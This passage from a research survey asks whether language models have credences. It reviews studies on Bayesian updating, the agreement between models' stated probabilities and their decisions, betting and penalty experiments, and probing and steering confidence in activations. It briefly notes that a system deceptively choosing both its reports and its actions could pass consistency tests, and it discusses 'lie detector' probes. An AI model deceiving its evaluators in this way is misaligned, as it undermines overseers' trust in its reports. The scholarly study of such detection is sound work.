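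Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined these models, mainly the versions based on Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time. The copy trained on true choices did so 69% of the time, and the original model about a third of the time, which is chance level. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes's rule requires when the user's tastes are fixed. When the copy trained on the program's guesses disagreed with the program, it usually preferred the program's second choice to the program's third.

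Good recommendations could still come from a shortcut, so Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user's tastes. They then put these decoded beliefs into the exact formula for expected utility. For the copy trained on guesses, the formula agreed with the program 86% of the time, hardly more than the 84% for the copy's own recommendations. For the other copy, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that it encoded useful information about the user that its recommendations didn't fully use.

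They also replaced part of the network's activations with the pattern for a particular taste, such as a strong preference for low prices. The copy trained on guesses then changed or kept its recommendation as the new belief required in 77% of cases, with equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that didn't. The other copy did so in 52%, where chance would give 50%. This comes close to the test of *use* that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. But the replacement worked only when the researchers altered many tokens and layers together, and the result concerns one narrow task that the original model could barely do.

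### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference

A language model that sees three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" will usually label a fourth correctly, although its parameters haven't changed. This is in-context learning. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that it is implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, the model has learned in pre-training that texts come from many different sources or tasks. The examples in a prompt shift probability towards the tasks that would produce them, and the model predicts the next token accordingly:

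$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{next} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\,p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $\theta$ is the hidden task or source.

Even if this is right, the credences it describes are about the text. Suppose 2% of documents come from flat-earthers, who complete "The Earth is" with "flat" 90% of the time, and other authors do so 1% of the time. Before reading anything else, a good predictor gives "flat" a probability of about 3%. Then it reads a complaint about NASA that is 50 times as likely to come from a flat-earther. The probability that the author is a flat-earther rises to about 51%, and the probability of "flat" rises to about 46%. Both updates follow Bayes's rule. But the complaint is no evidence about the shape of the Earth, so a person whose credence in a flat Earth rose from 3% to 46% on reading it would have made a serious mistake.

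The martingale test depends on the same distinction. A language model's probabilities for sequences of text are coherent by construction, because it calculates each token's probability given the tokens before it. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 as the first answer in a list and an average of 0.58 as the second, the two numbers are consistent, and the second answer is just slightly less likely to be "yes". They conflict only if both answers are supposed to come from the same source, like the pollster's randomly ordered calls, or to express one credence in one claim.

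So Falck and colleagues' result counts against a specific version of Xie's proposal, in which the model treats the examples as interchangeable draws from one hidden source. Filbry and colleagues cite related findings that models weight examples differently depending on their position and are Bayesian only on average over different orderings. A Bayesian who thought the source might change partway through would also give recent examples more weight, and in real documents the topic often does change. These results don't rule out the broader proposal that models infer something about where a text came from. Small networks trained on artificial processes do track hidden states in roughly this way.

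The proposal has much less support when extended to beliefs about the world. The coefficient that Imran and colleagues measured compares versions of a text with the sentences in different orders, so a model doesn't pass automatically. It rises gradually with model size, which is the best evidence that pre-training produces something like Bayesian updating on propositions. But the proposition in that test concerns the favourite author of whoever is speaking, which is nearly a fact about the text. The accurate updates in ProteinWorld came from written calculation, and those in the flight task from special training, so implicit inference learned in pre-training doesn't explain either.

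An experiment could separate the two kinds of updating by changing what a passage reveals about its author without adding evidence about the claim. This should change the system's text predictions but not its credence in the claim. Andrews and Sarkar came close to this test with irrelevant remarks about coffee and phone batteries, which affected the stated probabilities of GPT-OSS-120B even though it is a post-trained assistant.

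## Inferring probabilities from what the system chooses

Credences are supposed to guide action. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has heart disease will order a test that she would skip if she thought the disease very unlikely. If a model's choices are unrelated to its stated probabilities, those probabilities don't explain what it does, even if they are calibrated and coherent.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give the example of a medical model that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it might treat questions as a burden on the patient. A developer would need to improve the model's probabilities in the first case and change its priorities in the second.

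### Belief and preference in the same choice

It is hard to tell these explanations apart because a choice reflects belief and preference together. Suppose an agent with credence $p$ that a patient is ill has to decide whether to order a test. Missing an illness costs it $M$, and an unnecessary test costs it $T$. Testing has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)\,T < p\,M, \quad \text{that is, when } \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{T}{M}.$$

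If a missed illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the agent tests whenever its probability of illness, $p$, is above 0.1. If they are equally bad, it tests only when $p$ is above 0.5. So an observer who sees the agent order a test can't tell whether it considers illness likely or gives a missed illness a lot of weight. Observing its choices for more patients doesn't help, because if we triple its odds of illness for every patient and divide $M$, the ratio of the two harms, by three, it makes exactly the same choices.

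Ramsey's and Savage's theorems separate an agent's probabilities from its values by comparing its choices among many gambles on the same prizes, but they require the agent to value those prizes consistently. Experimenters who study people usually pay them and assume that they prefer more money to less. An experimenter can write "+1 point" in a language model's prompt, but that doesn't make the model prefer more points to fewer.

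The same ambiguity affects failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task. A model that takes on a task where failure has bad consequences, and fails, may therefore have chosen sensibly based on too high an estimate of its chances, or it may have disregarded the consequences.

### Tests that leave the preferences open

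Yamin and colleagues look for tests that work whatever the model's preferences are. They ask for a probability in one context and a decision about the same case in another, so the model can't adjust one to fit the other. This is an advantage over experiments on people, who remember the first question and may act differently because of it.

The first test requires the stated probability to contain all the information about the outcome that the decision reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of being ill. It sends 100 of them for testing, and 45 of those turn out to be ill, compared with 15 of the other 100. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 are ill. But an agent whose credence really was 30% for every patient would have had no way to pick out the patients who were more likely to be ill. Something in the model distinguished those patients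 that was not included in the stated probability.

This check doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. Whether the agent gives more weight to missed illnesses and tests most of these patients, or gives more weight to waste and tests few, the tested patients should be no sicker than the rest. This remains true if the agent chooses partly at random or is averse to risk in ways that expected utility theory doesn't allow.

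Yamin and colleagues make one assumption about preferences: the value of an action may depend on whether the patient is ill but not on anything else about the patient. A model might underestimate how much age raises the risk of illness but still test older patients more readily because it prefers to follow a guideline. It would fail their test even if it reported its credences honestly. The assumption is hard to avoid, because without it we could explain any pattern of choices by saying that the agent prefers to test exactly the patients it tests.

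An agent that stated random numbers and made random choices would pass this first test. The second test therefore asks whether choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With two options this is simple, since the model should order the test more often. The models in the study had three: diagnose the illness, diagnose its absence, or defer. Let $q_a(p)$ be the share of cases with stated probability $p$ in which the model takes action $a$, and let $d_a$ be how much more the agent values that action when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average

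$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a$$

must then never fall as $p$ rises. The researchers don't know the values of $d_a$, so a computer searches for any that work. In this invented example, 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for "defer" and 1 for "ill" work.

| Stated probability | "Healthy" | "Defer" | "Ill" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.40 |
| High | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.50 |

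The share of "healthy" diagnoses rises slightly at the last step, which looks wrong on its own, but the model moves even more cases from "defer" to "ill".

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when it behaves as some roughly rational agent would if its credences were the stated probabilities. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the reports than to proving them. A system that chose both its reports and its actions to deceive could also pass.

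### How much the choices add

The study covered GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. The models used real records to judge whether patients had structural heart disease or diabetes. They also diagnosed feverish and crying children in cases generated from probability models built by a paediatric expert. There were 200 cases in each diagnostic setting, with five repetitions.

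All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't change this. A statistical failure can be too small to matter, so Yamin and colleagues also measured how much knowing the model's decision, as well as its stated probability, improved their predictions of who was ill. In the example of the 200 patients, knowing the decision would reduce the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.1875, about 11%. The table gives the same measure for the real models.

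| Setting | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |

The improvement was reliably above zero in eight of the 16 cases. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the violations are small for the strongest models. That seems right for fever and diabetes but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek's decisions added twice as much as those in the invented example.

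The second test went better. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability changed. In six others they didn't clearly move at every step, and in one, Llama on fever, they moved slightly in the wrong direction.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. Suppose its reasoning leads to 20% for a patient when it states a probability, and to 40% for the same patient when it makes a decision. The report might be honest and the decision might follow from the 40%, but the decision would still carry information that the 20% doesn't. Rounding could have a similar effect if the model writes "30%" for everything between 25% and 35%.

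The models' stated probabilities also broke the law of total probability, and the models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this test. So a model's stated probabilities can be incoherent and still describe fairly well what guides its choices.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that a hidden degree of belief $z$ affects every answer a model gives, and ask whether $z$ alone can predict all of those answers. They don't treat the probability the model states as the belief itself.

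The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and considered whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it considered which of two groups in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result.

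The model answered 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked for a probability, as a number, a phrase or a range. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the rest stated the stakes in one of three ways:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient;
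- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

An agent that maximises expected points, or minimises expected costs, should say yes in all three when its probability is above 20%. Other versions set the threshold at 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

For each decision question $j$, Smolin and Wilder fit the equation

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

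The ratio of $\alpha_j$ to $\beta_j$ sets the threshold, the value of $z$ at which the model says yes half the time, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its choices change there. Suppose the threshold is 0.20. With $\beta_j = 4$, the model says yes 90% of the time when $z$ is 0.30 and 4% of the time when $z$ is 0.10. With $\beta_j = 1$, the figures are 63% and 31%, so the belief predicts the model's choice much less well. Assuming that the stated probability equals $z$ on average puts $z$ on the scale of a probability.

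The researchers fitted the equations to one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, a generalisation of AUROC (0.5 is chance), and by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and $R^2$ about 60% to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, to GPT-5.6 Terra, from 2026.

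Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions. It should have improved them if a model's bets had depended on one thing and its screening decisions on another.

The fitted thresholds make this first result easier to achieve, because a model can be predictable without doing what the prompt says. If it always screens above 35% when the prompt says 20%, the equation simply learns the 35%. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test, in which they replaced the separate equations with a single one:

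$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right),$$

where $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They could now fit the equation to two ways of stating the stakes and predict answers to the third, or fit it to two domains and predict the third. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers almost perfectly and had an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the wording and the domain were new. Weaker models became much harder to predict.

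For the best models, the single numerical probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, which is encouraging for people who can only ask a model for a number. The number was a worse summary for weak models.

Weak models also responded to how the prompt stated the stakes, often needing a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed threshold in all three forms. Suppose a weaker model says that an event is 60% likely but declines a bet on it that gains two points or loses one. This looks like evidence against a belief of 60%, because the model should accept such a bet at any probability above 33.3%. But if it reliably accepts such bets when its stated probability is above 65%, one quantity still explains its choices. The model might be averse to risk when betting,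 or its "60%" might not mean what ours does. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold directly as probabilities.

### Beliefs that change with the reasoning

The estimates of $z$ treat a model as having one belief about each patient. To test how far this holds, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain without asking them to settle on a number. They collected five passages of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five separate times after each passage.

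About half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from which passage of reasoning the model had written. So if it averaged 25% after one passage and 40% after another, the difference was often more than chance variation in how it put a settled opinion into numbers. Its decisions also varied with the reasoning. Stated probabilities predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage than when they followed different ones. But predictions from a different passage usually still did better than chance, so the runs also had something in common.

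This makes the innocent explanation of the failures in the medical study more plausible, since the system may reason differently when it states a probability in one context and makes a decision in another. It also somewhat supports the view that a system's beliefs belong partly to a particular conversation.

### Models that answer whatever the penalty

Other experiments found a much looser connection between confidence and choice. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models test questions with one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. An agent that wants points should answer only if its credence is at least

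$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

That is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, and neither their decisions nor their stated confidence changed much as the penalty rose.

The effect lowered scores most on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. The table gives average scores on that exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores divided by $1 + \lambda$ to make them comparable. Always abstaining would score zero.

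| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual score | Score if its stated confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |

Most of these models' losses came from not acting on their own stated confidence. If they had acted on it, they would still have done slightly worse than by never answering, because they were overconfident.

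Wang and colleagues also report how often each model's decision matched the one its stated confidence called for. This rate can mislead, since a model that always states 100% and always answers would match every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of the ten models at these penalties (62%), but its score of −0.775 was worse than the −0.610 of DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, which had the lowest rate (12%).

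The models may not have been trying to earn points. With a credence of 0.5 and a penalty of 100, answering loses 49.5 points on average, so a model that answers must either value the act of answering at more than 49.5 points or give points very little weight. The second seems more likely, because the size of the penalty hardly affected the models' choices. If so, we can infer almost nothing about a model's credence from its choice to answer.

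The prompt may have encouraged this. The scoring rule was followed by "Provide your best answer in your own words", which might lead an instruction-following model to answer rather than abstain. Wang and colleagues added an instruction for the model to use its confidence to decide, and to abstain when not confident enough. This changed very little, but the prompt still included the sentence requesting a best answer.

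### Bets against a market

Bets have a similar problem, and an additional one when the price is itself evidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, took 366 forecasting questions from Metaculus and got stated and answer probabilities from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet part of an imaginary $100. If the market gives an event a probability $m$ and the model's credence is $p$, it should bet "yes" when $p > m$ and "no" when $p < m$. With a logarithmic utility for money, the share of its money to bet on "yes" is

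$$\frac{p-m}{1-m},$$

or about 18% when $p$ is 0.554 and $m$ is 0.454.

No model bet more than 79% of the time in the direction its probabilities implied, and the GPT models bet the wrong way more often than not. In a simpler case, where the event was a fair coin landing heads and the market price was 0.25 or 0.75, every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side.

The prompt told the model to form a fresh estimate after it had seen the market price. It would be reasonable to move towards the price, which reflects what other people think. This can explain a smaller bet but not a bet in the other direction. If the new estimate is a weighted average $wp + (1-w)m$, its distance from the price is

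$$wp + (1-w)m - m = w(p - m),$$

which has the same sign as before. A fresh estimate could land on the other side of the price by chance if the model's original estimate was close to it, but pure chance would produce the right direction about half the time, not less.

Something more systematic must therefore have affected the GPT models, possibly the worked example in the prompt. The coin prompt that Pal and colleagues published includes an example bet on "yes" and another on "no", but their published prompt for a Metaculus question includes only a bet on "yes". A model that tended to copy the example would often bet on "yes" even when its own estimate was low. If that happened, the coin test wouldn't have detected it.

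In another test, which involved no money or points, researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether the model changed it. A model with sensible credences should stand by its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means this pattern held perfectly, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when answer probabilities were used to measure its confidence, so it was generally more likely to abandon an answer when its confidence was higher.

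### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Choice | What the researchers assume the model wants | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnose or defer | Anything that depends only on the action and the illness | Stated probabilities miss some information, often little |
| Smolin and Wilder | Screen, vote, predict or bet | Fitted to its choices, then the stakes in the prompt | One number predicts strong models well |
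| Wang and colleagues | Answer or abstain | The points in the prompt | Models nearly always answer |
| Pal and colleagues | Bet "yes" or "no" | The money in the prompt | Bets often go the wrong way |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Smolin and Wilder's first analysis could perfectly predict the choices of the model that is told to screen patients above 20% but screens them above 35%, yet that model would fail a test based on the instructed threshold for every patient between 20% and 35%. A model that answers every question would have an overwhelming preference for answering, and it could likewise pass the tests in the medical study because its choices carry no information about the outcome and never move in the wrong direction.

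The criterion can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Terra's choices changed with the stakes in the prompt, unlike those of the models in the penalty experiment. Newer and stronger models may be better at this, as the trend across Smolin and Wilder's nine models suggests. But Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, also ignored the penalties, and GPT-4o bet against its own forecasts even though it handled the coin bets perfectly.

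The task probably matters most. Smolin and Wilder's thresholds ranged from 5% to 33.3%, so following the instructions meant acting on a modest suspicion about a patient or a player. In the penalty experiment, following the instructions at high penalties meant refusing to answer a question unless the model was at least 91% sure, and models are trained to answer questions. The format may matter too. Wang and colleagues asked for the answer, the confidence and the decision in one reply. Kumaran instead asked models in a separate step whether to give or withhold an answer, and found that stated confidence predicted the decision. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving GPT-5.6 Terra the penalty experiment and by running the kidney cases with thresholds of 91% and 99%.

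### What successful prediction shows

For an interpretationist, if attributing credences to a system predicts its choices well, that is nearly all it takes for the system to have them, but the predictions must come from treating the system as rational. A program that declines every bet is perfectly predictable, but we learn nothing about its beliefs from that. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we need some standard of what a rational agent would do, because strange enough beliefs and desires can fit any behaviour.

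By that standard, the predictions for new wordings and new domains are better evidence than the ordinary ones, since they work only if the model treats the stakes as a rational agent would. They justify an interpretationist in saying that GPT-5.6 Terra had a degree of belief about whether a patient had kidney disease. But they cover only single yes-or-no decisions. Interpretationists also attribute beliefs together with desires, and in these experiments the prompt supplied the goals, which the model more or less adopted. When models ignore a penalty of 100 points, an interpretationist has to say either that they want very strongly to answer or that describing them in terms of beliefs and desires doesn't work in that case.

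A mentalist needs more evidence than this, because the number $z$ is part of the researchers' statistical model and nobody has found it in the network. All 16 answers about a patient respond to the same profile, so they could vary together without any shared internal state. Given "aged 70, with diabetes", the network might produce "screen" by one computation and "accept the bet" by a separate one. The researchers would still find one number that predicted both answers, because that number would summarise the patient's profile.

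The experiment with different passages of reasoning partly answers this objection. In it, the patient stays the same and the model's probabilities and decisions still vary together, so something besides the patient's profile must connect them. But that connection runs through the written reasoning, which the model can read both when it states a probability and when it decides. Some mentalists might accept a state that is partly in the written text, as they might for a person working with pencil and paper. Those who want a state inside the network would have to keep the text fixed, change the activations that seem to represent the belief, and see whether the stated probability and the decision change together.

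## Looking for confidence inside the network

Researchers have to find activations that carry information about a model's confidence before they can change that confidence from the inside and see whether the model's choices change too.

### Reading and changing activations

In a large model, one layer's activations for a single token are a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in that space, so the further a point lies in one direction, the more the property applies. A linear probe looks for such a direction. It multiplies each number in the list $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

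$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A toy network might have two activations per token. If the activations are (2, 1), the weights $w$ are (1, −0.5) and $b$ is 0, the total is 1.5 and the probe gives 0.82.

Steering changes the activations while the network is running. Researchers average the activations for high-confidence cases, subtract the average for low-confidence cases, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations for a new question. In the toy network, adding (−2, 0) changes the activations to (0, 1) and the probe's output to 0.38. The probe's output is calculated from the activations, so that change is guaranteed, and researchers run the experiment to see whether the model's answer changes too.

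A probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses. If the hard questions in a test happen to be longer than the easy ones, a probe could predict mistakes by reading question length from the activations, even when the model's confidence has nothing to do with length. This also happens with information about confidence itself. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind decoded both correctness and stated confidence from Gemma 3 27B at points in the prompt where steering did not change the model's stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly reports that probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but that this did not make them good predictors of its behaviour.

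Interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the model's output depends on the activations, but they can also mislead. A large enough change to the activations may break the network, so good experiments include control positions or random directions and check that opposite changes have opposite effects. A direction that raises stated confidence might represent an assertive tone rather than confidence itself. Researchers therefore need to know both what a direction represents and how changing it affects the output.

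### The search for a truth direction

Ordinary probes need labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations for both. To remove the difference between the words themselves, they subtracted the average "Yes" activations from the first set and the average "No" activations from the second. They then searched for weights that minimised the average of

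$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

where $p^+$ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true and $p^-$ its probability that the "No" version is true. The first term is zero when the two sum to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions with models from before 2023. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so for each test they counted whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose from 82.1% to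 83.8%, so the activations still carried right answers that the model did not output. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models.

But truth isn't the only property that satisfies the formula. Suppose every prompt mentions what Alice thinks the answer is. Exactly one version of each question then agrees with Alice, so a probe that detects agreement with her could have a loss of zero. More generally, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that the method assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge, though it may be something else.

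The method is also badly suited to measuring credences. A probe that reports 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16, even though those probabilities are coherent, and it can reduce the loss only by moving them towards 1 and 0. The search therefore favours extreme probabilities however unsure the model is. It also selects directions on which the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, so finding afterwards that they do is no evidence that the result is a credence.

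Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) found that such probes failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, the accuracy of the supervised probe described earlier collapsed on negated sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether truth directions survive logical transformations and the move from statements to question answering. The problem still seems unsolved, since the subtitle of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) mentions role-play failures and spurious correlations.

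Probes do better at a narrower task, predicting whether the model's own answer is right. Cacioli trained them on different layers and tokens of Gemma 3 4B, the small model he later taught to state its confidence. On new trivia questions, the probes had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the model's stated confidence before that training. The best probe read a middle layer at the last token of the answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations from before it began to answer. The probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with how often the model was right in 50 attempts.

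These probes show that small models contain a good deal of information about their likely mistakes that isn't reflected in their stated confidence. The probes still rely on labels or repeated answers, and one of them may learn to recognise hard questions without finding anything the model uses as an estimate of its own accuracy.

### Steering a model towards or away from answering

People are more likely to keep quiet when they are unsure of an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They ran a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The experiment used 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

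In the first phase the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the answer probability of the chosen option and, in a separate step, asked the model to state its confidence. They used another 1,000 questions to correct the answer probabilities for overconfidence. The correction was large for GPT-4o, which answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, and was equivalent to raising the temperature to 4.1.

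The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its corrected confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would abstain on, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. On the fitted curve, the chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose, from about 73% at a confidence of 57%, to 50% at about 77%, to about 27% at 97%.

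That 77% is on the researchers' corrected scale, so it should not be read as a standard the model had set itself. It corresponds to a raw answer probability of about 99.98% if the other three options share the remainder equally. The prompt also advised the model to choose "5" if unsure and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so an abstention might express the belief that all four options were wrong. Confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

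In the third phase, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations. They took the second-phase activations for 25 correct answers given with high confidence and 25 given with low confidence, and used the difference between the two averages to steer the model on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push, as one would expect if the latter led it to answer more of the doubtful questions.

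Steering could have worked by making Gemma more confident, or by making it more likely to answer at a given level of confidence. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps, separated the two. Shifts in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and changes in the rule relating confidence to abstention accounted for 26.2%.

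The steering result is stronger than the mediation result. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained when "5" was more probable than any of the real options. The "confidence" pathway measured how far probability had moved from "5" to the leading real option. That is nearly the same thing as the choice, so the pathway was likely to dominate. The steering vector has a related weakness, because the researchers chose the 50 answers by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in abstaining. Part of the vector might therefore represent a readiness to answer rather than confidence that the answer is right. Building it from the first phase, when the model could not abstain, would be a cleaner test.

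In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but the models did not apply it literally. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained under the original prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept one that worked. The results of the penalty experiments in the previous section, where models answered almost everything, may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts as much as the models' use of confidence.

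### Whether a state with several dimensions can be a credence

Stated confidence was a worse guide to correctness than answer probability in these experiments. But each predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the other. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so they measured at least partly different things.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in corrected answer probability. Adding one confidence measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. They conclude that both measures reflect a richer internal state, and that each captures only part of it.

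The same activations predicted whether Gemma's answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the answer probability, so "richer" does not mean more accurate here. The probes alone also can't establish that both measures are read from one state, because thousands of numbers will often predict two quantities better than either quantity predicts the other. The other DeepMind study gives some reason to doubt that they are, since interventions just before the answer had no effect on the confidence Gemma stated later. But its questions, unlike these, had no listed options, so the model had less to evaluate before it answered.

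If Kumaran, Daw and colleagues are right, the richer state may not be a credence. A credence in one proposition is a single number, so two different numbers can't both be the model's credence that its answer is right. They might be credences in different propositions, perhaps the first that option 2 is correct and the second that an examiner would accept the model's answer, but then the two numbers should nearly always agree.

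A state with several dimensions can still contain a credence. Human brain states have many dimensions too. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 for both a fair coin and an untested bent one presumably has different brain states in the two cases. The difference affects how readily she would revise her credence, but the credence is the same for both coins.

Assigning a credence is harder when different dimensions guide different decisions. Suppose a model's answer probability and stated confidence are 0.9 and 0.5 for question A, and 0.6 and 0.8 for question B. If the model always acts on the average of the two, both questions count as 0.70, and that average is a reasonable candidate for its credence. But suppose it uses the average when deciding whether to abstain, and gives answer probability four times the weight when betting. For betting, the values are 0.82 for A and 0.64 for B. The model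 is then more confident about A when it bets but equally confident about both when it decides whether to answer, so no single number for each question would serve as its credence in both decisions.

Smolin and Wilder found that adding a second hidden number hardly improved their predictions of models' decisions, which favours a fixed combination. Nobody has yet run the corresponding test with activations, which would involve steering along one direction and checking whether bets, abstentions and requests for more information all change as they should if a single credence had changed.

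### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might make up a confidence figure when asked, or it might report an evaluation it has already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested this by placing the request for a rating after the answer. A token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break just after the answer can't depend on the request. Steering those activations still changed the confidence that Gemma 3 27B later stated. The effect was greatest at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35. This suggests that the model evaluates its answer, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked.

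A swap experiment supports this account. The researchers took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence answer to another question. Gemma's stated confidence fell, though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had much less effect. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

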